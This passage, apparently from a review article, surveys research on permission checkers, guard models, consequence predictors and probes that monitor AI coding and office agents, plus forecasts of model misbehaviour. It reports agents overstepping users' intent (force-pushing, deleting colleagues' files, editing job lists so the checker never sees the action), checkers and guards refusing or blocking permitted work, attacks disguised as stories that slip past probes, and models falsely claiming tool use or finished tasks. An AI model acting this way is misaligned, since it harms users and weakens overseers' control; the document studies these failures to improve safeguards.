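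The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the miss rate more than doubles. The 17% matters most to users, and it is also the least certain figure because it corresponds to only 9 of 52 actions. For a share p of n cases, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%. For the synthetic leaks, the range is 4.4% to 7.3%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the two sets contain different kinds of danger. Sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong under almost any request, while deleting a branch is wrong only if the user did not want it deleted.

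The interval does not account for errors in how Anthropic chose the actions. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, so the results are probably better than they would be on new actions.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users. Even for employees, the share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common dangerous calls are. By the earlier odds formula, a block multiplies the odds that a call is dangerous by 0.83 ÷ 0.004, or about 208. If one checked call in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. Anthropic considers false alarms tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

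In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The checker treats the general request as permission for the force-push. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. A test that measured only whether the checker recognizes dangerous commands would not have revealed its main weakness.

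### The checker compared with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that auto mode should be compared with what users actually do, and by then users were approving 97% of permission requests.

For a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the checker the same commands. The table also includes the combinations that Anthropic did not list, calculated from the published totals.

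| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so they would have been a poor backup. They also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

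The experiment is good evidence that people approve requests out of habit, although the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than real users. It is weaker evidence about the checker, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. Most of the earlier misses came from mistakes about consent, which are unlikely with such commands. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used or how many harmless commands the checker blocked in the experiment.

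In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

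These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, with 24 in each involving serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the seriously harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide part of a real benefit.

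Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The comparison therefore cannot separate the checker's effect from differences in the work.

Anthropic also hired outside firms to run adversarial tests. In one, the checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and some of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never received. Anthropic cautions that neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

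### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is hard to judge. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests vary in how direct the wording is, how many targets it could match and how much damage a mistake could do. One request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". An answer key lists the targets the agent may change, and the test environment also contains similar targets that are off limits, such as a colleague's jobs.

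The researchers ran the requests in isolated containers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and recorded 253 actions that changed something. A stronger model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the answer key, and a human reviewer agreed with Opus on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | All actions | Reached the checker | File edits that skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions | 142 | 91 | 51 |
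| Out-of-scope actions allowed | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) |
| Permitted actions | 111 | 69 | 42 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) | 0 |

More than a third of the actions never reached the checker. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files as ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it edited the list directly, and auto mode allows such edits without checking them. A better danger estimate would not help, because the system does not compute one for these edits. The gap matters most in projects whose files control live systems. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode still exempts most edits in the working folder, but not edits to protected files and folders.

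Of the 160 actions that reached the checker, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so a block did not indicate whether an action was allowed. This is a failure of discrimination, which the miss rate alone does not show, and a stricter checker would probably have blocked more of both kinds. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

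Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic's test cases came from ordinary work in which an agent overstepped, while AmPermBench deliberately places forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Both figures can be right, and neither predicts the miss rate for a user whose requests are vaguer than those of Anthropic's employees but clearer than those in the benchmark.

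### Three products on the same requests

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code and on two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and the Qwen team's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a checker.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
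|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The rows can't be used to rank the checkers, because each checker judged the actions of its own product's agent. As in the earlier test, none of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Decisions also varied between runs. In three rounds on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

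In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) had reported that the checker in OpenAI's Codex rejected 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. Its miss rate was therefore 9.7% on OpenAI's test set, compared with 93% on AmPermBench. OpenAI had changed the model behind the checker between the two tests, but the choice of actions probably explains most of the gap. OpenAI's set consisted of unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, many of which would look dangerous whatever the user had asked for.

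To find the cause of the misses, Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without running them, changing one condition at a time. They first switched to a stronger model from the same vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning step, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, those refusals helped raise false alarms from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and recognizing what users intended, but that advantage evidently did not extend to AmPermBench.

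More information about the targets did not help either. Across nine models using the same checking procedure, the average miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with both tool outputs and each target's current owner and status added.

### Rules missing from the request

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user had not specified whose files to delete. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Even if the checker had been told who owned the files, it would not have known that a colleague's files were off limits.

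AmPermBench's design makes such cases common. Its broadest requests refer to "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", but the answer key still permits actions only on the user's own jobs.

Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the missing rules. The sentence named the environment and usually the owner and the part of the software the agent should stay within, but it did not list the permitted targets. The table shows the checkers' decisions on the same recorded actions.

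| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which moving a threshold alone could not have caused. The checkers had become better at distinguishing permitted actions from forbidden ones, although their models and instructions had not changed.

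Once the request included the rules, extra information about the targets became useful. Across the nine models, stating the rules cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them to 2%. The outputs helped most with job cancellations, because a command may identify a job only by its number. The checkers still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had only the rules, but 4% when they also had the outputs.

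The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Most of the out-of-scope actions had come from agents guessing what the user meant, so a clear request prevented them before any checker had to rule on them.

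These results are close to a best case. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were always correct and complete. Users would forget some rules and word others badly, and the researchers did not test incomplete or mistaken rules.

### A fault of the estimate or of its inputs

Most of the misses on AmPermBench happen because the checker's inputs lack the information it needs. If a user asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" and nothing else in the input narrows the request, it supports cancelling a colleague's job as much as cancelling the user's own. A checker with only this information can block both or allow both, but it cannot tell them apart. The robot with the pan of wax had a similar problem, because its ordinary camera could not show the temperature.

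Arguably, a good checker should block an action, or ask the user, whenever permission is unclear. Anthropic's instructions support this, since they treat everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. By that standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a mistake no matter what the request left out. But a strict checker would also block many permitted actions, because they rest on the same vague requests. Asking the user is better than blocking, but frequent questions would bring back the habit of approving without reading, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often a checker would have to ask.

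Some errors remained even when the checker had the rules. Codex rates authorization and risk separately, which makes its mistakes easier to trace. Under the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized. In one of the two runs with the rules stated, it rated only 6 as authorized and 76 as low on authorization. Codex still approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated low on authorization and medium on risk, almost always explaining that the damage would be small or reversible. In those cases it estimated consent correctly but wrongly approved the action because of how it combined that estimate with its estimate of harm.

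In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use evidence of permission when they have it. They kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence, so a model needed that evidence to tell allowed cases from forbidden ones. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once the company withdraws it. Two of eight guard models judged all 160 test cases correctly. The other six made errors even though the evidence was in their input. One approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations, and another, built to detect harmful content, approved 72.

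Two models made no errors on that test, but only one did nearly as well on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control policies. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. GPT-OSS Safeguard was right on 84.2%, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

Jing and colleagues also found that a checker can have a low miss rate because it fails to reach a decision. When they asked a smaller model for a structured review, it gave no usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and the system blocked the operation each time. Refusals by Claude Code's stronger model reduced its misses in the same way. This problem becomes visible when false alarms are counted as well as misses.

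Anthropic's 17% miss rate probably comes more from the checker's judgment than from the information it was given. In the misses that Anthropic described, the checker had the user's words but interpreted them too broadly. Adding a rule might prevent a particular mistake, such as force-pushing during a clean-up, but the checker would still have to judge which actions a general request allows.

Users can now give the checker many of the missing rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to describe trusted services and add block rules in plain language. Users can override some blocks, but not all, by explicitly asking for the exact action. The checker also reads a project's standing instructions, which it did not receive in March. A limit stated only in conversation is less reliable, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message containing it. For a firm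 limit, Anthropic recommends a separate "deny" rule, which blocks the action before the checker judges it. Yang and colleagues put their rules in the request, so their results do not show how well the checker applies rules from a settings file.

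## Guard models and consequence predictors on unfamiliar agent tasks

The permission checkers in Claude Code and Codex apply written instructions. Other developers train a model on examples of agent behaviour to estimate danger, or have a model predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Either method may work only for the tools, record formats and dangers its developers had in mind. Researchers have tested this mostly by developing an estimator on one benchmark and applying it to another.

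### Labelling an action or predicting its result

A trained guard model receives the user's request and the record of the session, often including the next proposed action. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a probability. It learns from labelled sessions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents one such guard, notes that records of real agent runs are expensive to collect, hard to scale up and limited by privacy. Some developers train on generated sessions instead.

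A consequence predictor estimates what will happen if the agent goes ahead with an action. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each action looks routine, and no harm occurs until the agent creates the link. A good predictor would already raise its risk estimate when the agent moves the file. Some predictors are language models that describe the expected result in words and give it a risk score. Others are small networks that summarize the session as a list of numbers and update that list at every step, like the world models used for robots.

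### Predicting danger several steps ahead

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven language models as predictors, five in each of two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with rules about which tools and data an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household chores. In each test, the researchers gave the predictor a recorded run up to a certain point, the next proposed action and a set of safety rules. The predictor had to predict whether that action would break a rule and, if so, which one.

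Horizon 1 is the proposed action and horizon 2 is the action after it. The horizons go up to 6 in HarnessAudit and 3 in IS-Bench. In an example from the paper, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version containing personal details and then acknowledges that the job is done. Starting from the inspection, the correct answer is "risky" at horizon 3 and "safe" at horizons 1, 2 and 4.

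In Zhao and colleagues' tests, recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flagged, fell sharply after horizon 1 for several models, while accuracy hardly changed. The paper charts recall at each horizon without listing the values, so the exact size of the changes is unclear. With Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit, recall at horizons 2 to 6 stayed below its horizon 1 value in every test condition, although it did not fall steadily. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and some models in IS-Bench partly recovered at later horizons.

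Accuracy can hide missed dangers because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky:

| Predictor | Risky actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rarely warns | 10 | 10 | 95% | 20% |
| Often warns | 40 | 60 | 93% | 80% |

The least accurate predictor detects by far the most danger. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some real models had lower accuracy but steadier recall than others.

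The researchers also varied whether the predictor received the full rules for the task or only rules extracted from a set of training cases. In IS-Bench, a third version gave only general advice on household safety. Full rules could improve recall, but their effect on accuracy was less consistent. High accuracy with weak recall was most common in IS-Bench when the predictor had only the extracted rules or the general advice. Missing information partly explains this pattern, because the scoring always used the full rules and a predictor, like the coding agents' permission checkers, cannot reliably flag a breach of a rule it was never given.

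A model can judge consequences well and still have low recall at later horizons. To be right about horizon 4, it must also predict what the agent will do in the next three steps, and the agent could reasonably have done something else. Predicting the right violation one step too early counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Scoring predictions of whether any violation will occur within six steps would be more lenient, and perhaps closer to what an operator needs.

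### Safety scores with correct and inverted predictions

Zhao and colleagues then gave predictions to working agents. With optional advice, the agent could consult the predictor but didn't have to follow it. With enforced checks, a gate blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high and returned it to the agent for revision. In another condition, the researchers inverted every prediction, and in a further one they replaced each prediction with the actual result of running the action in a sandbox. The table gives HarnessAudit scores out of 100, with safety before the slash and task completion after it.

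| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.5 / 89.8 |
| Optional advice | 73.4 / 84.4 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 75.1 / 83.3 |
| Enforced checks | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 78.3 / 85.2 |
| Enforced checks, inverted | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 | not reported |
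| Enforced checks, sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 | not reported |

Enforced checks raised the safety scores of all four agents here but used about six times as many tokens (units of text). In IS-Bench, enforced checks raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents.

The inverted predictions produced the highest safety scores. These scores depend on penalties for violations, so an agent that does nothing can score perfectly. An inverted gate blocks whatever the predictor considers safe, which is probably most of what an agent proposes, so little work gets done. The safety score alone therefore cannot show whether a predictor recognizes danger. Adding task completion is still not enough for a fair test, which would require a comparison with a gate that blocks the same share of actions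 at random.

The paper's other corruptions are weaker evidence that agents ignore predictions, because the four that deleted, garbled, padded or replaced the explanation left the predictor's verdict of risky or safe intact. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Qwen could therefore stay safe without knowing the reason for a block, though it finished less of its work. Gemini did worse on both scores when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled, so it evidently made some use of the explanation.

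The sandbox results suggest how much safety could improve with more accurate predictions. Giving Gemini the real outcome of each action instead of an ordinary prediction raised its safety score by 10 points, but doing the same for Qwen and GLM did not improve theirs. All three models still committed violations because the sandbox tests one action at a time and only against the available safety checks.

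Optional advice could also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent about to file a compliance report queried the predictor, which returned a risk estimate of zero. The agent cited this estimate in its reasoning and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In an IS-Bench run with enforced checks, the predictor blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though the strip was still live.

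### Thresholds carried from one benchmark to three others

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to predict the next state of the session without writing the prediction out as text. From this prediction, the network calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up. The training target for the second score is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. A check takes about 0.025 seconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred, which uses a language model to predict consequences.

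The researchers trained the network on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger accumulates over many steps. They set the network's thresholds with the conformal rule described earlier for robot arms, using the highest score in each safe run. They applied the same thresholds to three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate dangers, such as planted instructions and leaked passwords.

| Benchmark | Safe runs interrupted | Unsafe runs caught |
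|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| AgentDojo | 29.4% | 76.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 9.8% | 77.2% |

False alarms and misses both increased on every new benchmark. When Abbasi and colleagues moved hijack detectors between domains, false alarms rose in some domains and misses in others, which suggested that the scores had shifted. Such a shift alone would not have raised both errors on the same benchmark, so the ranking of runs must also have become worse on these benchmarks.

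The SafetyDrift figures are uncertain. For every detector tested there, the shares of safe runs interrupted and unsafe runs caught are multiples of 1/27, so 3.7% probably means one false alarm in 27 safe runs. If so, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 19%, and only the increase on AgentDojo is clearly larger than chance would explain. The increase in misses is harder to attribute to chance, because the miss rate exceeded 22% on all three new benchmarks.

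Other detectors were less stable across benchmarks. TRACES, which also tracks risk over a session, caught 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift but 16.2% on Agent Security Bench. The guard from *AgentDoG 1.5* interrupted 59.3% of safe runs on SafetyDrift and 0.9% on ASSE-Security. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating their own thresholds with data from the deployment setting.

They also ran an "online" test, in which GPT-5.1 worked through 100 ASSE-Security cases with mock tools. DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19% to 73%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94% to 90%. The paper lists a target false-alarm level of 0.6 for this test, which by its formula would allow alarms on 60% of safe calibration runs. The test therefore apparently used different thresholds from those that produced the 3.7% in the table.

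### Written rules and general models on held-out actions

Hand-written rules can also fail on unfamiliar actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared 170 such rules with general-purpose language models not specially trained as guards. Each system had to allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for human review. The table counts a dangerous action as missed if the system allowed it, with or without a warning.

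| | Accuracy, 630 familiar actions | Accuracy, 189 held-out actions | False alarms, held-out | Misses, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95.4% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus a new set for cloud services | not reported | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
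| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

Yang explains the rules' failure by distinguishing two kinds of threat. Some dangerous actions contain a telltale string, such as a command to delete the whole disk. Others look like harmless ones, as when an agent reads a stored password either to debug a program or to steal it. Adding rules improved results for threats with telltale strings but changed nothing for databases, software packages and hard-to-judge monitoring tasks. Opus correctly judged 78% to 86% of the cases in those three categories.

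The paper concludes that rules can never separate such pairs. That is true if the system receives identical information about both actions, but then a language model could not separate them either. The models mostly succeeded, so the test cases must have contained some usable difference, such as the data's destination. Rules could in principle use that difference too, but someone would have to anticipate every variation.

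The drop from 95.4% to 48.1% also exaggerates the effect of novelty. Yang scored the 630 actions with a patched version of the rules and deliberately filled the held-out set with attacks that resemble ordinary work. Such attacks would probably be far rarer in ordinary traffic.

The best way to combine rules and models also depended on the data. On familiar actions, the most accurate system reached 98.3% by applying the rules and letting Sonnet make a verdict stricter only when its confidence was high. On the held-out actions, a similar combination reached about 78%, worse than a strong model alone, because it kept the rules' false alarms. To choose the better system, an operator would need to know in advance whether the incoming actions are familiar.

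### Confidence in unfamiliar formats

A guard's probability matters when a system sends uncertain cases to a person. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities stay reliable when the input format changes. It measured expected calibration error, which groups cases by the model's confidence in its label and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a guard is 95% confident in its label for each of 100 sessions but labels only 55 correctly, the gap is 40 percentage points.

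The starting point was Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model for chat prompts and replies. Its error was between 2 and 9 points on those familiar formats, but 49 points on records of agent sessions. On two benchmarks where the guard must apply a policy supplied with the case, its error was 41 and 40 points. A guard with errors this large would confidently pass many dangerous sessions without sending them to a reviewer.

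The researchers retrained the guard on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. Training pushed the guard's confidence in one version towards the average probability it gave the correct label in the others. For example, if the guard is 90% sure about the prompt but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% in the conversation and 30% in the agent record, the target for the prompt is 45%. Training also penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence. The calibration error on the three new benchmarks fell to between 6 and 10 points.

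When Pham and colleagues left out the confidence training, the calibration error rose to between 25 and 38 points, but the F1 scores stayed about the same, so a test of labels alone would not have shown the difference. Rescaling all the probabilities by one factor, chosen on the familiar training formats, still left calibration errors of 12 to 22 points.

A guard model can also label text from one source well and text from another poorly. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained guards on seven collections of chats and agent records and tested them on two other collections of chat and moderation data. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell only from 89% to 81%, but its F1 score fell from 91% to 37%.

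Some of that drop is a base-rate effect, because F1 is lower when dangerous cases are rarer. But the published scores also limit how many cases the guard can have caught:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + all errors)

Qwen3Guard misclassified 18.55% of the new messages and had an F1 of 36.9%, which implies that the unsafe messages it caught made up 5.4% of the total. The same calculation for LlamaGuard3-8B on the same messages gives 14.9%, so at least 14.9% of the messages were unsafe. Qwen3Guard therefore caught at most 37% of the unsafe messages, compared with at least 84% on familiar sources.

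### Activation probes on very long inputs

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe requires far less computation than a second language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes for Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These probes classify the user's request rather than the agent's next action.

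The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs, then hid attack requests in long inputs filled with code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score for each of 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
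| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because the code has far more tokens than the attack. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms on long inputs. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token input causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token one does so 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of a single token with an unusually high score.

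Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. The other fix addressed only the problem of length. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. When the probe sent uncertain cases to a language model, the combination had a lower overall error than the language model alone and used the language model for fewer than 10% of inputs.

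### How close the tests come to real use

None of the error rates in this section come from a guard or predictor running in a live service, though some of the test sets contain material from real users.

| Test | What changed | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Prediction horizon and safety rules | Simulated agent runs |
| Lin and colleagues | Benchmark | Benchmark runs, plus a live agent with mock tools |
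| Yang | Set of actions | Curated actions |
| Pham and colleagues | Input format | Benchmarks |
| Mo and colleagues | Source of text | Public data sets, including real chats but no agent sessions in the held-out part |
| Kramár and colleagues | Input length and type of attack | Harmless prompts partly from real traffic, with attacks written by experts or generated |

The Gemini probes come closest. Their false-alarm tests used prompts from real users, with personal details removed, and the training and test prompts came from different Google products. But the researchers created the long inputs artificially by adding public code to shorter requests. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Measuring how often the deployed probes miss attacks would require finding attacks that raised no alarm.

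*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs agents on LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use for real products, though the tasks are still a benchmark. Between 52% and 57% of the stronger models' failures there came from leaving out a required tool call. A guard that only judges proposed actions would miss these failures, because the agent never proposes the missing call.

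## Forecasts of a language model's misbehaviour checked after release

Guard models estimate the danger of one session or action at a time. Before releasing a new language model, a developer also needs an estimate for the whole system, such as how often it will invent facts or help with a crime once people use it. The developer can check this estimate after release by measuring the same behaviour in production. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They calculated the estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, so GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the main test.

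### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. These tests show how a model copes with hard cases but not how often such cases arise. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary conversations instead:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
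2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real replies.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model gets the same request, and if it falsely claims to have checked a timetable, the grader flags the reply as a lie about tool use.

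Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine mostly cover misaligned conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. They compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it left out business accounts, coding agents, file attachments and software that calls the model directly.

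### How the researchers fixed and scored the forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, which they used in the main analysis. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. OpenAI did not have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

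The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The other predicts rates from the difficult-prompt tests, using a line fitted to results from just three earlier models, and covers nine of the 20 categories. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast was p, the score is

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

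A lower score is better. To test whether an average advantage could be due to chance, the researchers recalculated the average for every possible combination of positive and negative signs on the category differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

| Forecasts | Better than unchanged rates | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
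|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, with corrected comparisons | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that the researchers found after looking at the outcomes. One had weakened the difficult-prompt estimates, and the other was a copying error in a GPT-5.2 rate. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues therefore do not count the final 0.047 as a confirmed result. The forecasts that existed on release day had no clear advantage over either alternative.

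The score also penalises underestimates of danger, the errors that matter most for safety, less than overestimates. If the grader flags 10 replies in 100,000, a tenfold overestimate (a forecast of 100) adds 67 points per 100,000 replies to the best possible score, while a tenfold underestimate (a forecast of 1) adds only 14.

### Direction and size of the changes

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, 13 of the rates covered by both the simulation and the difficult prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts for 7. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the difficult prompts for 16.

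Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The simulation's correct forecasts for extremism could easily have been wrong too. For GPT-5.1, it forecast a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of roughly one reply in about 200,000 replays. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult-prompt test in 7.

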